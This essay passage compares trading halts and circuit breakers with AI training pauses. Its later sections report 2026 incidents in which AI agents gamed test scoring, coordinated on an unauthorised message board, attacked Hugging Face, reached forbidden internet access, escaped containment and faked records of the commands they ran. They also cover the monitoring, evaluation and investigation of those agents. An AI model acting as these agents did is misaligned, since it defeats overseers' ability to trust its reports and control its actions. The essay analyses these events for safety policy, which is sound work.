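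effect = (halted stock now − halted stock an hour before the halt) − (comparison stock now − comparison stock an hour before its move)

The first bracket includes the effects of both the price move and the halt, and the second should remove the effect of the move. Average volume, volatility and trading costs did not differ significantly between the two periods. But under the first version of the halt rule, a price had to move by more than 10% to trigger a halt, twice the minimum for the comparison group. Some of the comparison events may therefore have been milder, which would make the halts look worse than they were.

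Another approach is to compare stocks that have a halt rule with stocks that don't. Brogaard and Roshak were able to do this because American regulators introduced automatic halts for different groups of stocks at different times. Guillaumie and colleagues report that Brogaard and Roshak found the rule made extreme price moves rarer and smaller. Hautsch and Horvath report that the same research also found that prices reacted too little to news. These are effects of the whole rule, including how people trade when they know a halt is possible, and they may differ from the effects of an actual halt.

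Halts can also distort measurements of how news affects prices. In *Breaking news*, Winkelmann and Yao (2026) studied halts that begin immediately after the release of economic data. Standard methods estimate the effect of news from a sudden jump in price. When a halt spreads the move over time, these methods can give the wrong answer no matter how much data an economist collects. Winkelmann and Yao developed a test that allows for the delay when checking whether prices match the news.

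The effects of training pauses are even harder to measure. Three of the four pauses in 2026 followed an accident, so a company that pauses probably already has a problem. Four cases are also too few for a matched comparison. The closest equivalent to a near miss would be a similar accident after which a company kept training, but companies have little reason to publicise those.

### Volatility and trading costs

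The main cost of trading quickly is the bid-ask spread, the gap between the highest price a buyer is offering for a share and the lowest price a seller is asking. A wide spread usually means traders are unsure of the right price. *Nasdaq Trading Halts* (Christie, Corwin and Harris, 2002) measured spreads and volatility after Nasdaq halted trading in stocks because of news. Its results and those of three other studies show how much the choice of comparison matters.

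| Study | Halts | Compared with | Volatility afterwards | Other effects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lee and colleagues | NYSE halts | Similar price moves without a halt | 50% to 115% higher | Volume 230% higher |
| Christie and colleagues | Nasdaq news halts with a quick reopening | Normal levels | More than nine times as high | Spreads more than doubled |
| Hautsch and Horvath | 195 automatic halts on Nasdaq, 2010–2014 | Similar moves before the rule existed | About twice as high for 30 minutes | Spreads about 20% wider for an hour |
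| Guillaumie and colleagues | 4,250 halts on EU exchanges, 2016 | The ten minutes before the halt | Slightly lower | Spreads slightly wider |

Volatility after a halt shows the largest increase when compared with normal levels, and it shows a decrease only when compared with the minutes before the halt. Studies that used similar price moves as the comparison found results in between. These studies deserve the most weight, and they suggest that halts make prices more volatile for a while.

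Lee and colleagues found that the extra volatility after a halt faded within hours, although trading volume stayed high into the third day. Both effects depended partly on the amount of media coverage, which supports the suspicion that some of the effect came from the news. In Hautsch and Horvath's sample, volatility was already higher than in the comparison group half an hour before the halt, possibly because traders were rushing to finish their trades.

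In the EU, the effects were small. Guillaumie and colleagues found no significant change in volatility over the two minutes after a halt, but an average fall of 1.7 basis points (hundredths of a percentage point) over ten minutes. Spreads were 3.4 basis points wider over the first two minutes but only 0.8 wider over ten. *Managing excess volatility* (Clapham, Gomber and colleagues, 2017) also found that volatility was lower after halts in Germany and Spain and liquidity was worse, meaning it was harder to trade without moving the price.

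The choice of comparison can't explain the whole difference between Europe and America. On Nasdaq, median volatility was higher just after a halt than just before it, even without adjustment. European exchanges often keep their limits secret and end their auctions at random times, which may make halts harder to exploit. None of these studies isolates that effect.

Higher volatility isn't always bad. Some of it comes from trades that the halt delayed, and some from prices moving to where they should be. Wider spreads are a clearer cost, because everyone who needs to trade quickly pays them.

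There is much less evidence on market-wide halts. *Liquidity Provision during Circuit Breakers and Extreme Market Movements* (Goldstein and Kavajecz, 2000) examines the NYSE around the halts of 27 October 1997. According to Guillaumie and colleagues, it concludes that the halts did not calm the market. Limit orders expired at the end of that day, and many traders were unwilling to resubmit them the next morning, so the market had few orders to absorb new trades.

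The four halts of March 2020 are harder to interpret. The MIT Golub Center for Finance and Policy quotes the NYSE's account that on three of the four days the market settled near its 7% loss for most of the remaining session. A successful halt should have that effect. But *The dark side of stock market circuit breakers*, by Vereckey, reports that Hui Chen, who worked on the model of a perfect market, saw "no obvious signs of market dysfunction" as prices approached the limit. Chen thinks the market would probably have been fine without the halts. With four cases and no comparison group, either view could be right.

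### How quickly traders find a price

A market can be volatile and still be finding the right price, so Hautsch and Horvath tested price discovery separately. For each halt, they defined the stable price as the first price afterwards that held for at least ten minutes without a clear trend. They then compared the whole move, from the start of the halt to the stable price, with the part complete after one minute, two minutes and so on. Nobody trades during a halt, so for those minutes they calculated a price from the waiting orders.

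A score of 1 means that the price had, on average, finished adjusting, and a score above 1 means that it still had further to move in the same direction. After sharp rises without a halt, the score was 1.09 after both one and two minutes, and its difference from 1 did not become insignificant until the fourth minute. With a halt, the score was much worse after 30 seconds, at 1.74, but it reached 1.00 after a minute, so traders found the price about three minutes sooner than without one.

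That gain is real but small, and it appeared only after price rises. After sharp falls, the price was about right within half a minute with or without a halt. Fear of crashes led to circuit breakers, yet these halts did little for price discovery in falling stocks.

The result also leaves out 37 of the 195 halts, because Hautsch and Horvath could find no stable price within an hour. Their sample sizes imply that they excluded at most 24 of the 1,755 comparison moves. Prices therefore failed to settle much more often after halts than after similar moves in ordinary trading, and the estimate of faster price discovery applies only to halts after which prices settled within an hour.

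Guillaumie and colleagues used a different, two-step test. *P*(before) is the price ten minutes before the halt, *P*(last) is the last price before trading stopped, *P*(auction) is the reopening price, and *P*(after) is the average price over the next ten minutes.

1. ln[*P*(after) / *P*(before)] = *a* + *b* × ln[*P*(last) / *P*(before)] + surprise
2. ln[*P*(auction) / *P*(last)] = *c* + *d* × surprise + error

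The surprise is the part of the later price that could not be predicted from the move before the halt, and *d* is the share of that surprise already contained in the auction price. Across all stocks, *d* was 0.34, compared with 0.12 for the ordinary midday auctions that some exchanges hold daily. Guillaumie and colleagues conclude that halts resolved about a third of the uncertainty about prices.

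That conclusion needs a large qualification, because by the paper's rule *d* has no useful economic meaning when *b* equals 1, and across all stocks *b* was 1.02, not significantly different from 1. The figures for large companies are easier to interpret. Their *b* was 0.80, which means that prices overshot before the halt and about a fifth of the move later reversed. Their *d* was 0.30, which means that the auctions incorporated a little under a third of the surprise, and prices adjusted to the rest after the market reopened. A few minutes of ordinary trading might also have corrected some of the overshoot, but the midday auctions can't be used to measure how much because they take place when nothing unusual is happening.

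Price limits have a worse record than halts. Guillaumie and colleagues cite studies of Japanese and Turkish stocks in which limits delayed price discovery, and a study of the Kuala Lumpur exchange in which limits as wide as 30% imposed serious costs without improving price discovery. When a limit keeps the price from moving further while trading continues, no one learns where it would have settled. A partial training pause may leave a similar gap, because smaller runs may not show how the largest run would have behaved.

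### Where halts did best

The clearest contrast is between two ways of reopening a Nasdaq stock after a news halt. When traders had only five minutes to post prices before trading resumed, Christie and colleagues found the ninefold rise in volatility shown above. When a stock reopened the next day, after traders had had 90 minutes to post prices, the effect on volatility was much smaller and the effect on spreads was not significant. Christie and colleagues attribute the difference to the extra information that traders received during the halt. But the overnight wait also gave people time to read the news and may have let the excitement fade, so the difference can't all be attributed to the 90 minutes.

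The quick reopenings resemble OpenAI's early restart of its cybersecurity tests in July 2026, before the people in charge understood the problem.

Shorter halts sometimes work better. Clapham and colleagues found this in Germany and Spain, and Hautsch and Horvath think the five-minute Nasdaq halts could be even shorter because prices settled early in them. These results probably differ from those of Christie and colleagues because that study covered halts called for news, which takes time to digest. Price moves triggered the automatic halts, and the waiting orders may already have contained most of the information traders needed. The useful length of a halt seems to depend on what people still have to find out.

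How a trading halt affects a market depends partly on whether traders can learn what they need to know during it. Magnani and Munro (2018), in *Dynamic Runs and Circuit Breakers*, tested a cooling-off period in a laboratory market whose participants feared a sudden need for cash. The effect of a halt varied with the quality of the information arriving, and halts had perverse effects when the information was poor. This is a warning for training pauses, because a pause gives a company more time but doesn't by itself improve the tests it runs.

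Halts have worked well when the problem was a shortage of buyers and the exchange made the shortage public. *Stock Market Crashes and the Performance of Circuit Breakers* (1993) covers a small stock market during the crash of October 1987. The exchange published order imbalances an hour before its auction, so buyers could see how much selling there was. Halts reduced both the imbalance at the next day's opening and the initial loss, much as Greenwald and Stein's theory predicts. They did not affect where prices ended up in the longer run.

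Halts in Europe also looked better under extreme stress. On 24 June 2016, the day after the UK voted to leave the EU, exchanges in the sample called 1,250 halts, compared with about 70 a day in the previous week. Many stocks stopped several times in quick succession. Guillaumie and colleagues found that volatility in those stocks was on average 24 basis points lower in the ten minutes after the last halt than in the ten minutes before the first, and spreads were 60 basis points narrower. In calmer periods, spreads had widened after halts. But the comparison starts from one of the most turbulent mornings of the year, and conditions would probably have improved without halts as traders absorbed the result.

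Halts in single stocks seem to do less damage than market-wide halts. Researchers at WFE, the international association of stock exchanges, found that American traders who normally supply liquidity were more reluctant to do so after market-wide halts. Market-wide halts may also bring smaller benefits. Chen and colleagues reason that halts can help when some traders know much more than others, but that such differences matter less for the market as a whole than for a single company.

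Finally, a halt depends on people who will use the time to trade against the trend. In *Circuit Breakers and Market Quality in High Frequency Markets*, Gillet, Ligot and Veryzhenko (2024) found that slower traders did this and helped prices reverse. High-frequency traders, whose computers buy and sell within fractions of a second, stopped supplying liquidity and traded more aggressively in the direction the price was already moving, which made recovery harder.

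## How much safety assessment fits into a short pause

Traders use a halt to absorb information that mostly exists already. Some of the information OpenAI needed in July 2026 also existed already. According to OpenAI, one of its models left the first note on an unauthorised message board on 12 May, and an internal team saw message-board activity and forbidden internet access later that month. But the leaders who dealt with the service outage in early July did not know about the board. A one-afternoon pause might have been enough to tell them what the team had seen, and so might a clear rule about whom to tell.

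The other facts a developer needs take longer to establish. Staff have to measure what a model can do, investigate any odd behaviour, fix problems in security or training methods, and test again. These tasks take very different amounts of time, and most depend on the result of the one before.

### Measuring dangerous capabilities

Outside testers have recently had about two weeks with a new model before its release. METR (2026) had remote access to Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.1 for 10 business days to judge how well the model could do AI research. METR relied mainly on background trends and information from Anthropic, and used its own tests only as a supplement. Anthropic supplied scores on 212 benchmarks (standardised tests), answers to a questionnaire and an interview with an employee.

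METR (2026) again had 10 business days to test Claude Opus 5.5, and ran five tasks. It did not try to verify whether the model stayed within any threshold in Anthropic's policies, or assess the model's alignment. Two weeks was therefore enough to run a few ready-made tests of one kind of ability. A developer deciding whether to continue training would also want to know other things, such as how well the model can hack and how willing it is to ignore instructions.

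More time with a model would not always have helped. In June, METR (2026) ran Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks, hoping to set a quick upper limit on the model's abilities. The model solved some tasks that every public model METR had previously tested had failed. The set was too easy to show where the model's abilities ended, so METR would have had to write harder tasks first. METR still judged that the model probably could not fully automate research projects lasting several weeks, based partly on the trend in earlier models and extra evidence from Anthropic. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities that matter for AI research were also getting harder to measure.

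The US government may get more time with a model. An executive order of 2 June 2026 told officials to design a voluntary scheme under which developers may give the government access to their most capable models for up to 30 days before release. A draft of the order had reportedly allowed 90 days, according to TechTarget. *Trump Issues Executive Order Seeking to Promote Collaboration with AI Developers*, a summary by the law firm Morrison Foerster, explains that the 30 days come before the release to "other trusted partners", so officials would see a model before the first selected customers do. But developers can offer less time or none. WSGR Data Advisor (2026), another law firm's publication, points out that the order sets no deadline for the government to respond. A developer could therefore wait the full 30 days without an answer, and it may learn little about how officials tested its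 model.

Tests just before release also come late. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing the final saved copy of a model could not have caught problems like the Hugging Face breach, which arose much earlier in development. Apollo, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, was preparing to become an embedded evaluator, so it had an interest in the conclusion. But the dates support it, since the message board was already in use during training. A training pause would let testers examine a model before the company has finished it.

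### Investigating odd behaviour

A capability test measures something chosen in advance. When a model does something unexpected, investigators first have to find out what happened, and they cannot know how long that will take.

The best record of such an investigation is METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). On 29 July METR agreed with OpenAI to examine the Hugging Face breach. Two METR employees and a Redwood Research employee planned to spend two days at OpenAI's offices. They had about 1,300 extremely long transcripts and more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had left for each other. Three people could not read all this, so they gave much of the analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable. They used about $400,000 of computing in total.

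The two planned days were not enough. OpenAI invited the investigators back on 5 and 6 August to clarify how it had assembled the data and to run more experiments, and again on 15 and 16 August to work with a more complete set of transcripts. Each visit led to substantial revisions. For example, until the third visit the investigators thought that "PHASEONE", a term that recurred in the messages, meant a stage of some joint project. It was actually an agent's name, and usually referred to an agent that had organised much of the cheating.

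METR published its findings on 26 August, four weeks after the agreement. About 1,200 agents had used the message board and about 700 had joined the attack. Within hours of setting up the board, the agents had worked out how to produce the correct answers to their tests. They kept going because they wrongly believed that the scoring system would also check how they had obtained the answers. METR concluded that they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scoring worked, not to steal answers. A repair that only hid the answers better would therefore have left the agents' main motive in place.

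Greenblatt (2026), the Redwood member of the team, reported a more reassuring finding in the summary *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. The agents only rarely seemed motivated to deceive humans, and were instead trying to fool the scoring system.

But the investigation left out the questions that matter most for a restart. OpenAI and the investigators had agreed on seven questions about what the agents did and why. None of the seven covered how the behaviour had arisen in training, whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances, or whether OpenAI's safeguards and planned repairs would work. The investigators also could not run new experiments on the model mainly responsible, because OpenAI had withdrawn it even from its own researchers.

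OpenAI studied some of those questions itself and published its technical report on the same day, 38 days after the alert that had set off its response. The report found that 198 of the test's 898 tasks had never been solved by any of its models before the incident, and that 93% of the tasks discussed on the message board were among those 198. It also found that complex cheating and unauthorised communication had become more common during a training run that contributed to the model. A plausible explanation is that training had rewarded some of the cheating, and that the agents kept trying when they met tasks they could not solve honestly. OpenAI took more than five weeks to reach this explanation, even with full access to its own records and strong reasons to hurry.

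A broader assessment takes longer still. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* assessed the risk from misaligned agents working inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, with their permission. The assessment covered one month, and METR published the report nine weeks after that month ended. Some of that time presumably went on redaction and editing, but a developer that wanted to read the conclusions before restarting training would have had to wait for them.

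### Repairs and evidence of alignment

The pauses of 2026 led to a good deal of security work: isolated research environments, restricted internet access, wider monitoring and external reviews. Much of this happened within weeks, because engineers often know how to fix a vulnerability once they have found it, and they can test the fix by attacking it.

OpenAI had some evidence that the repairs were worth making. It calculated that its new monitoring system, had it been running in July, would have caught the first relevant activity and paged the security team more than a day before the models breached Hugging Face. This calculation favours the system, because OpenAI had used the same incident to improve its monitoring of this kind of behaviour, and the next incident may look different.

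Checking a repair takes time too. According to METR, one of its employees spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's system for monitoring and securing its internal agents, and found several new vulnerabilities. OpenAI's case was worse. Its pauses were long enough to fix the vulnerabilities it knew about but not to find all the others, as shown by the September escape and the vulnerabilities that outsiders reported in October.

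Evidence that a model is aligned is different from evidence that it is well contained. After the breach, OpenAI built a test of how often a model compromises infrastructure while attempting the same cybersecurity tasks. The rate could fall more than a hundredfold when the model ran with the instructions and software that surround it in ChatGPT. That reduction is useful, but the model was the same in both conditions. Its behaviour depended on its surroundings, so it may not behave as well in another setting.

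OpenAI was still working on the models themselves when it described that work on 26 August. It was extending its use of graders that reward a model for stopping when a task is broken. It was also building training environments to teach models to distrust unauthorised instructions, and others to keep them within their permissions during long tasks. Around that time, Sam Altman said the company's unreleased models showed "various degrees of misalignment", according to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*.

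Anthropic's summer pause followed a similar pattern. The company told Nolan that Claude Mythos 5 had shown "motivated reasoning" by continuing to believe it was in a simulation after seeing evidence that it was on the live internet. Anthropic's blocking tool and tighter access controls would limit what such a model could do, but would not change how it reasons.

A pause of weeks produced repairs to containment but very little evidence that the models were aligned. The repairs are still useful, because good containment limits the damage a model can do, whatever its inclinations, and lets researchers study it more safely. But a company that restarts after such a pause is relying on its containment, and its models are getting better at finding gaps in it.

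### How far a pause gets

The durations on record suggest what a developer should plan for.

| Work | Time | What it addressed |
|---|---|---|
| Tests of Claude Mythos 5.1 (METR) and Claude Opus 5.5 (METR) | 10 business days of access each | Ability to do AI research |
| Government access under the June 2026 order | Up to 30 days | Security risks before release |
| Attacks on part of Anthropic's monitoring (METR) | 3 weeks | Whether the safeguards hold |
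| Outside investigation of the Hugging Face breach (METR) | 6 days on site; 28 days from agreement to publication | What the agents did and why |
| Internal investigation of the same breach (OpenAI) | 38 days from alert to report | Events, causes and safeguards |
| Risk assessment at four companies (METR) | One-month window; report nine weeks later | Misaligned agents inside the companies |

Suppose a developer stops training and starts a safety assessment from scratch. Building a suitable test takes 10 days and running it takes 5. The test produces an unexpected result, which takes 15 days to investigate. Fixing the cause takes 20 days and retesting takes 5. These figures are invented, but they are similar in size to the real ones above.

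| Step | Days needed | Finished on day | Finished on day, if the test already exists |
|---|---|---|---|
| Build the test | 10 | 10 | Before the pause |
| Run it | 5 | 15 | 5 |
| Investigate the surprise | 15 | 30 | 20 |
| Fix the cause | 20 | 50 | 40 |
| Retest | 5 | 55 | 45 |

The whole sequence takes 55 days. A 14-day pause ends one day before the test finishes running, so the developer restarts training without knowing that there is a surprise to investigate. If the test already exists, 45 days of work remain, and a 14-day pause ends nine days into the investigation. By then the developer knows that something is wrong but hasn't identified the problem.

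A six-week pause, the minimum length of Anthropic's current delay, leaves time for more of the work. Without preparation, the pause ends 12 days into the fix. If the test is ready beforehand, the pause ends two days into the retest, which needs three more days. If good records and an agreement with outside investigators also cut the investigation from 15 days to 10, the whole sequence takes 40 days and fits within the 42-day pause.

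In this example, 10 days of preparation help exactly as much as 10 more days of pause, and training can continue while people build the test. METR lacked this kind of preparation for Claude Mythos 5, because it had run out of tasks that were hard enough. Its investigation at OpenAI was partly prepared. METR had published a plan for investigating such incidents only the day before the agreement, and six of the seven questions closely matched ones in that plan. But the data were not ready, and gaps in them were a reason for both return visits.

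The example also shows the problem with fixing the length of a pause in advance. The developer can finish in five days if the prepared test finds nothing wrong, but the work takes 45 days if it finds a problem, and another round of fixing and testing adds 25 more if the retest fails. A two-week pause is therefore long enough only if the first test finds nothing, and nobody knows whether it will when the pause starts. Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, made a similar point when she told reporters that pacing should give a lab enough time to meet a safety bar, instead of imposing a fixed delay.

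In practice, the steps can overlap. OpenAI started isolating its systems long before anyone had finished investigating, and it was right to, because an open route to the internet needs closing whatever the investigation finds. Changes to training are harder to start early, because a company that misunderstands why its model cheated may spend 20 days training away the wrong behavior.

This work matters only if its result can change the decision to restart. The outside investigation of the Hugging Face breach had a limited role in the two-week RL pause. OpenAI had seen earlier drafts of METR's findings, but it ended the pause before METR published them and did not ask METR whether the repairs were good enough. The findings could still influence the largest RL run, which remained on hold. Anthropic's pretraining delay is more flexible. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails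 in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that it will last longer than six weeks if necessary. A bad result in early January could therefore postpone the run, if Anthropic is willing to act on it.

### No price to watch

The biggest difference between a trading halt and a training pause is that only a market has a public price. Researchers can measure how many minutes the price took to settle after a halt, but they can't make an equivalent measurement for a training pause.

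There are also very few people who could carry out such an assessment. Three outside investigators examined the most serious AI security incident of the summer. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that six METR employees have worked at Anthropic since October, using company equipment and office space. Anthropic can require them to redact certain sensitive findings. They are embedded evaluators, outsiders who have roughly the same access as employees and stay long term instead of visiting before a release.

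Much of what evaluators see has to stay private. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that some safety information could help malicious actors and some, such as details of the company's computing and training, is commercially sensitive. Anthropic's solution is to let evaluators see the evidence and publish their reasoned conclusions.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) followed three weeks later and examined how much AI was speeding up the company's own research. METR could share its main conclusions freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to avoid helping other developers. Full publication might not have settled the question, because much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. Researchers at both METR and Anthropic were very uncertain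 how to combine it, and they still lack a common measure of the speedup.

In the week of its August announcement, OpenAI said that its safeguards needed to catch up, while Anthropic's assurance that its own were good enough rested on a 186-page risk report, according to The Next Web. Two traders who disagreed this much about a stock could trade with each other, and the price would reflect both views. Outsiders could not combine the two companies' statements in a similar way, because the statements concerned different models and rested on evidence that outsiders could not see.

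Assessors also depend on the companies they assess, whereas traders can sell a company's shares without its permission. METR needed OpenAI's invitation, its data and its agreement on what to publish. METR acknowledged that worry about discouraging companies from inviting outsiders after future incidents had affected some of its drafting and redaction choices, though it stood by its conclusions. The same pressure will exist in every investigation that a company can refuse.

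Bank supervision may be a better model from finance than the trading halt. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) compares embedded evaluators to the supervisors that regulators sometimes place inside banks. A bank's loans, like a model's training records, are mostly private, and a few trained people have to judge them without a market price. These supervisors work all year, so they already know the bank when something goes wrong. Evaluators who know a developer's systems before a pause would likewise save some of the time METR spent in August learning what its data contained. But Irene Solaiman, head of policy at Hugging Face, warned that access is not enough and expertise and repeatable tests matter too.

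The models themselves make assessment slower. Some can recognise a test, which makes their good behaviour in it weaker evidence of how they will behave elsewhere. Testers then have to build more realistic situations or look for evidence inside the model. Investigators also learn a lot from the reasoning a model writes out before it acts, but that reasoning may be incomplete. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said in August that it does not always give an accurate picture of a model's motives. Testers have to infer more from a model's actions when less of its reasoning is visible.

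Even the record of those actions can be wrong. METR found at least 96 transcripts in which agents had made it look as if they had run one command when they had run another. The cases it saw were small trials and easy to spot, but it could not rule out having missed subtler ones. Stock exchanges face false orders and rumours, but they can normally trust their own record of which trades took place.

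### What the extra time is worth

Amodei argues that the value of a slowdown depends on which models researchers can study. When people proposed a pause in 2023, it made little sense to him because the models of the time could not act coherently in the world and were not capable of much deception or hacking. Studying alignment on them, he writes, was like doing experiments on bacteria to learn about human psychology. He calls today's models "an almost endless gold mine of insight" into how to build AI well and what can go wrong. If a slowdown gave researchers an extra year or two before models become critically capable, and they used that time for alignment, he believes the risk would fall greatly.

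The events of 2026 support the second half of this argument. No one could have studied how hundreds of agents organise an attack until there were agents able to do it, and OpenAI's investigation identified specific behaviours to train against. The first half is less convincing. The 2023 letter called on labs to agree on safety protocols and have outsiders audit them, which did not require a dangerous model. Three years later, OpenAI was still running cybersecurity tests without the monitoring it used elsewhere, and METR was still working out how outsiders should investigate an incident. Some of the preparation that would have made the 2026 pauses more useful could have begun in 2023.

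Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, which forecasts AI development, argues in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026) that making the risk very small will take many years of slowdown. He thinks a year or two is far too little, because he does not expect the field to know by then, with high confidence, how to align an AI far more capable than people, even with AI helping to do the research. Since the American lead over China is much shorter than the slowdown he thinks is needed, he concludes that a sufficient slowdown probably requires an international agreement. He would pause AI research as soon as possible to make time to negotiate one.

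Amodei and Lifland are partly talking about different goals. In September Amodei claimed that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk, which could still leave a good deal of it. In November he went further and wrote that the right choices can make the risks "very small", but he did not say how long that would take. Lifland reads him as implying that a slowdown within the United States would probably be enough, but acknowledges that Amodei does not say so outright. They disagree about how hard it will be to align systems much more capable than today's. OpenAI and Anthropic could not learn enough in a pause of a few weeks to settle that disagreement.

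Neither argument suggests that a single short pause would achieve much. Gaining an extra year would take almost nine six-week delays. By the median estimate from the model Lifland's group built, Anthropic's current delay will push back dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, because the company's other research continues. Lifland thinks this is slightly too low. Anthropic also waits 14 days before it uses a new model for capabilities research. If it kept to this wait throughout the period of rapid progress, the full automation of AI research would come about two weeks later, and the automation of nearly all office work about four weeks later, by the same group's estimates.

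These forecasts are very uncertain, and they measure how much later dangerous models arrive, not how much safety work gets done. Anthropic's staff have at least six weeks to better protect the next model's weights before there are any to steal. If they succeed, the delay will have been worth more than two or three days, but it may have been worth less if they fail and the run starts in January anyway.

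## The magnet effect and the rush before a pause

Nobody announced any of the 2026 pauses beforehand, so rival developers had no time to prepare. With notice, developers could get their tests and investigators ready, but they could also rush to train as much as possible before the pause began. A developer that rushed enough would lose very little by stopping.

Stock traders face a similar choice when a market nears a circuit breaker. If many sell early to avoid being locked in, they push the price towards the limit and help trigger the halt.

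### Magnet or momentum

The magnet effect is only the extra speed that a price limit causes as the price nears it. If a price has dropped 6% and the limit is at 7%, whatever pushed it down may still be pushing, so a quick fall through the last 1% may be ordinary momentum that would have occurred without the limit.

Chen and colleagues define the magnet effect precisely enough to calculate it. They start with a price some way above the limit and find the probability that it reaches the limit within a chosen period, such as 30 minutes. They then find the same probability for an identical market without a circuit breaker. The magnet effect is the difference between the two probabilities.

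An economist can calculate both in a theoretical model but can never observe both in a real market. Sifat and Mohamad consider this one of the main weaknesses of research on the subject. They single out Du and colleagues for trying to separate the magnet effect from intraday momentum in Korean stocks, where the team did find a magnet effect.

### Why traders might hurry

A fund that has to sell a large holding by the end of the day would normally sell in portions, because selling everything at once drives the price down. If a halt might close the market in the afternoon, waiting becomes risky, so the fund sells more in the morning, even if there are fewer buyers then. Other funds do the same, and the price falls further than if they had spread out their sales.

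Subrahmanyam (1994), in *Circuit Breakers and Market Volatility*, makes this argument formally. Traders who expect a halt bring their trades forward to a worse time, so a rule meant to calm prices can make them vary more. This can happen without panic, because selling early is sensible for each fund given the rule, even though all of them would do better if none did.

Subrahmanyam later argued that halts called at an exchange's discretion should be less prone to the problem than automatic ones. In a 1997 paper that Sifat and Mohamad describe, Subrahmanyam attributed the danger to well-informed traders, who withdraw their orders near the limit to avoid triggering a halt, which leaves the market thinner. Subrahmanyam proposed making the halt partly random so that these traders could not time their exit.

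People may also rush when they don't expect a halt. *Circuit breakers and market runs* models a market in which some investors sell early to get ahead of others, in case everyone suddenly needs cash later. If that need never comes, the early selling was wasteful, and a halt that prevented it would have helped. But a regulator may be unable to tell these sales from those of people who need the money now. AI developers also race without a deadline, so the damage from an announced pause should be measured against how much they would have rushed anyway.

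### Borrowers near the limit

Chen and colleagues reach the magnet effect by another route, through investors who have borrowed money to buy stock. Their model works as follows.

1. Optimists and pessimists disagree about how fast companies will grow. The optimists borrow from the pessimists and hold more stock than they could buy with their own money.
2. While the market is open, the optimists can manage the risk. If the price falls, they sell some stock and repay part of the debt.
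3. Once trading stops, nobody can adjust. Bad news during a long halt could wipe out a borrower, so no optimist is willing to enter the halt with borrowed holdings.
4. The optimists therefore have to sell everything they bought with borrowed money by the time trading stops. The only buyers are the pessimists, so the price has to fall to what the pessimists think the stock is worth.
5. Everyone can see this coming. The optimists start selling as the limit gets near, which lowers the price and makes it react more strongly to each piece of bad news.

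Suppose optimists think a share is worth $100, pessimists think it is worth $98, and optimists own 90% of the wealth. While the market is open, the price is the wealth-weighted average of the two, about $99.80. At the moment of the halt it is $98, however rich the optimists are, a loss of $1.80 on top of any change caused by the news. This also explains the model's odd result that the circuit breaker raises volatility near the limit by more when pessimists own less. The less they own, the less their opinion affects the price beforehand, and the further the price falls to reach their valuation.

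The 2017 version of the paper quantifies the effect for a market with daily volatility of 3% and a limit 5% below the opening price. When the price gets close to the limit a quarter of the way through the day, it can be 1.2% lower than it would have been without the rule. Volatility reaches 6% at the limit, almost twice its level without the rule. Three-quarters of the way through the day, the price is at most 0.3% lower and volatility peaks at 4.5%. A halt in this model lasts until the market closes, so a later halt is shorter and investors have less reason to escape it.

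These figures assume that optimists own 90% of the wealth and that the price could fall by any amount during the halt. Chen and colleagues also tried a version in which the price can only move in limited steps, so borrowers can safely keep some of their debt. The results were similar when optimists owned 30% or 60% of the wealth, but at 90% they reversed, and the circuit breaker raised the price and calmed the market. The paper's most striking figures therefore come from the case that depends most on how the model treats time.

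The effect reverses for a limit on price rises. Investors dislike the prospect of being locked in, so the threat of a halt lowers the price near either limit. This pulls a falling price towards the lower limit but holds a rising price back from the upper one. A related model, *Price Dynamics with Circuit Breakers*, suggests that tying the halt to volatility instead of price would weaken the pull.

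The published 2024 version adds that a circuit breaker can leave investors better or worse off overall, depending on why they trade. A halt blocks useful trades if investors trade mainly to share risk, but it saves some of them from losing money if they trade mainly on mistaken beliefs. The harm done by a training pause must also depend on what it interrupts. Delaying a model that would have helped medical research does more harm than interrupting work that companies do only to keep up with each other.

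### How fear brings the limit closer

A simple formula shows how much difference the extra volatility makes. Suppose the price is as likely to rise as to fall and moves in many small steps. Let *d* be its distance from the limit and *s* its volatility over the time left in the day. The chance that it touches the limit before the close is

P(touch) = 2Φ(−*d*/*s*)

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The 2 comes from symmetry. Once the price has touched the limit, it is equally likely to end the day above or below it if trading continues, so the chance of touching is twice the chance of ending below.

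With the price 2% above the limit and volatility of 1.5%, the chance of hitting the limit is about 18%. If fear of the halt doubles volatility to 3%, the chance rises to about 50%, even though nothing has happened to the companies themselves.

| Distance from the limit | Chance of touching it, *s* = 1.5% | Chance of touching it, *s* = 3% | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4% | 1% | 18% | 17 points |
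| 2% | 18% | 50% | 32 points |
| 0.5% | 74% | 87% | 13 points |

The increase is largest at a moderate distance from the limit and shrinks close to it, because there the price would probably have reached the limit anyway. Chen and colleagues find the same pattern in their model. The table exaggerates the effect far from the limit because it doubles volatility at every distance, while in the model volatility rises mostly near the limit.

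A regulator who sets the limit using past prices from a market without a circuit breaker will see less volatility than the market would have with one, expect too few halts and make the limit too tight.

### China in January 2016

China's securities regulator may have made that mistake. After a turbulent 2015, it introduced a market-wide circuit breaker based on the CSI 300, an index of 300 large companies. A 5% fall would stop trading for 15 minutes, and a 7% fall would close the market for the day.

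On 4 January 2016, the first trading day under the rule, the index hit both limits. After the 15-minute halt, it fell the rest of the way to 7% in seven minutes. On 7 January it hit both again, and the whole session lasted 30 minutes. The regulator suspended the rule the same day.

This looks like a textbook magnet effect, because the two limits were only two percentage points apart and anyone who had sat through the first halt knew that the second would last until the next day. But China's market was already so volatile that it would have hit a 5% limit fairly often even if nobody had feared the limit. According to Vereckey, Chen argues that China needed a wider limit than the United States for this reason.

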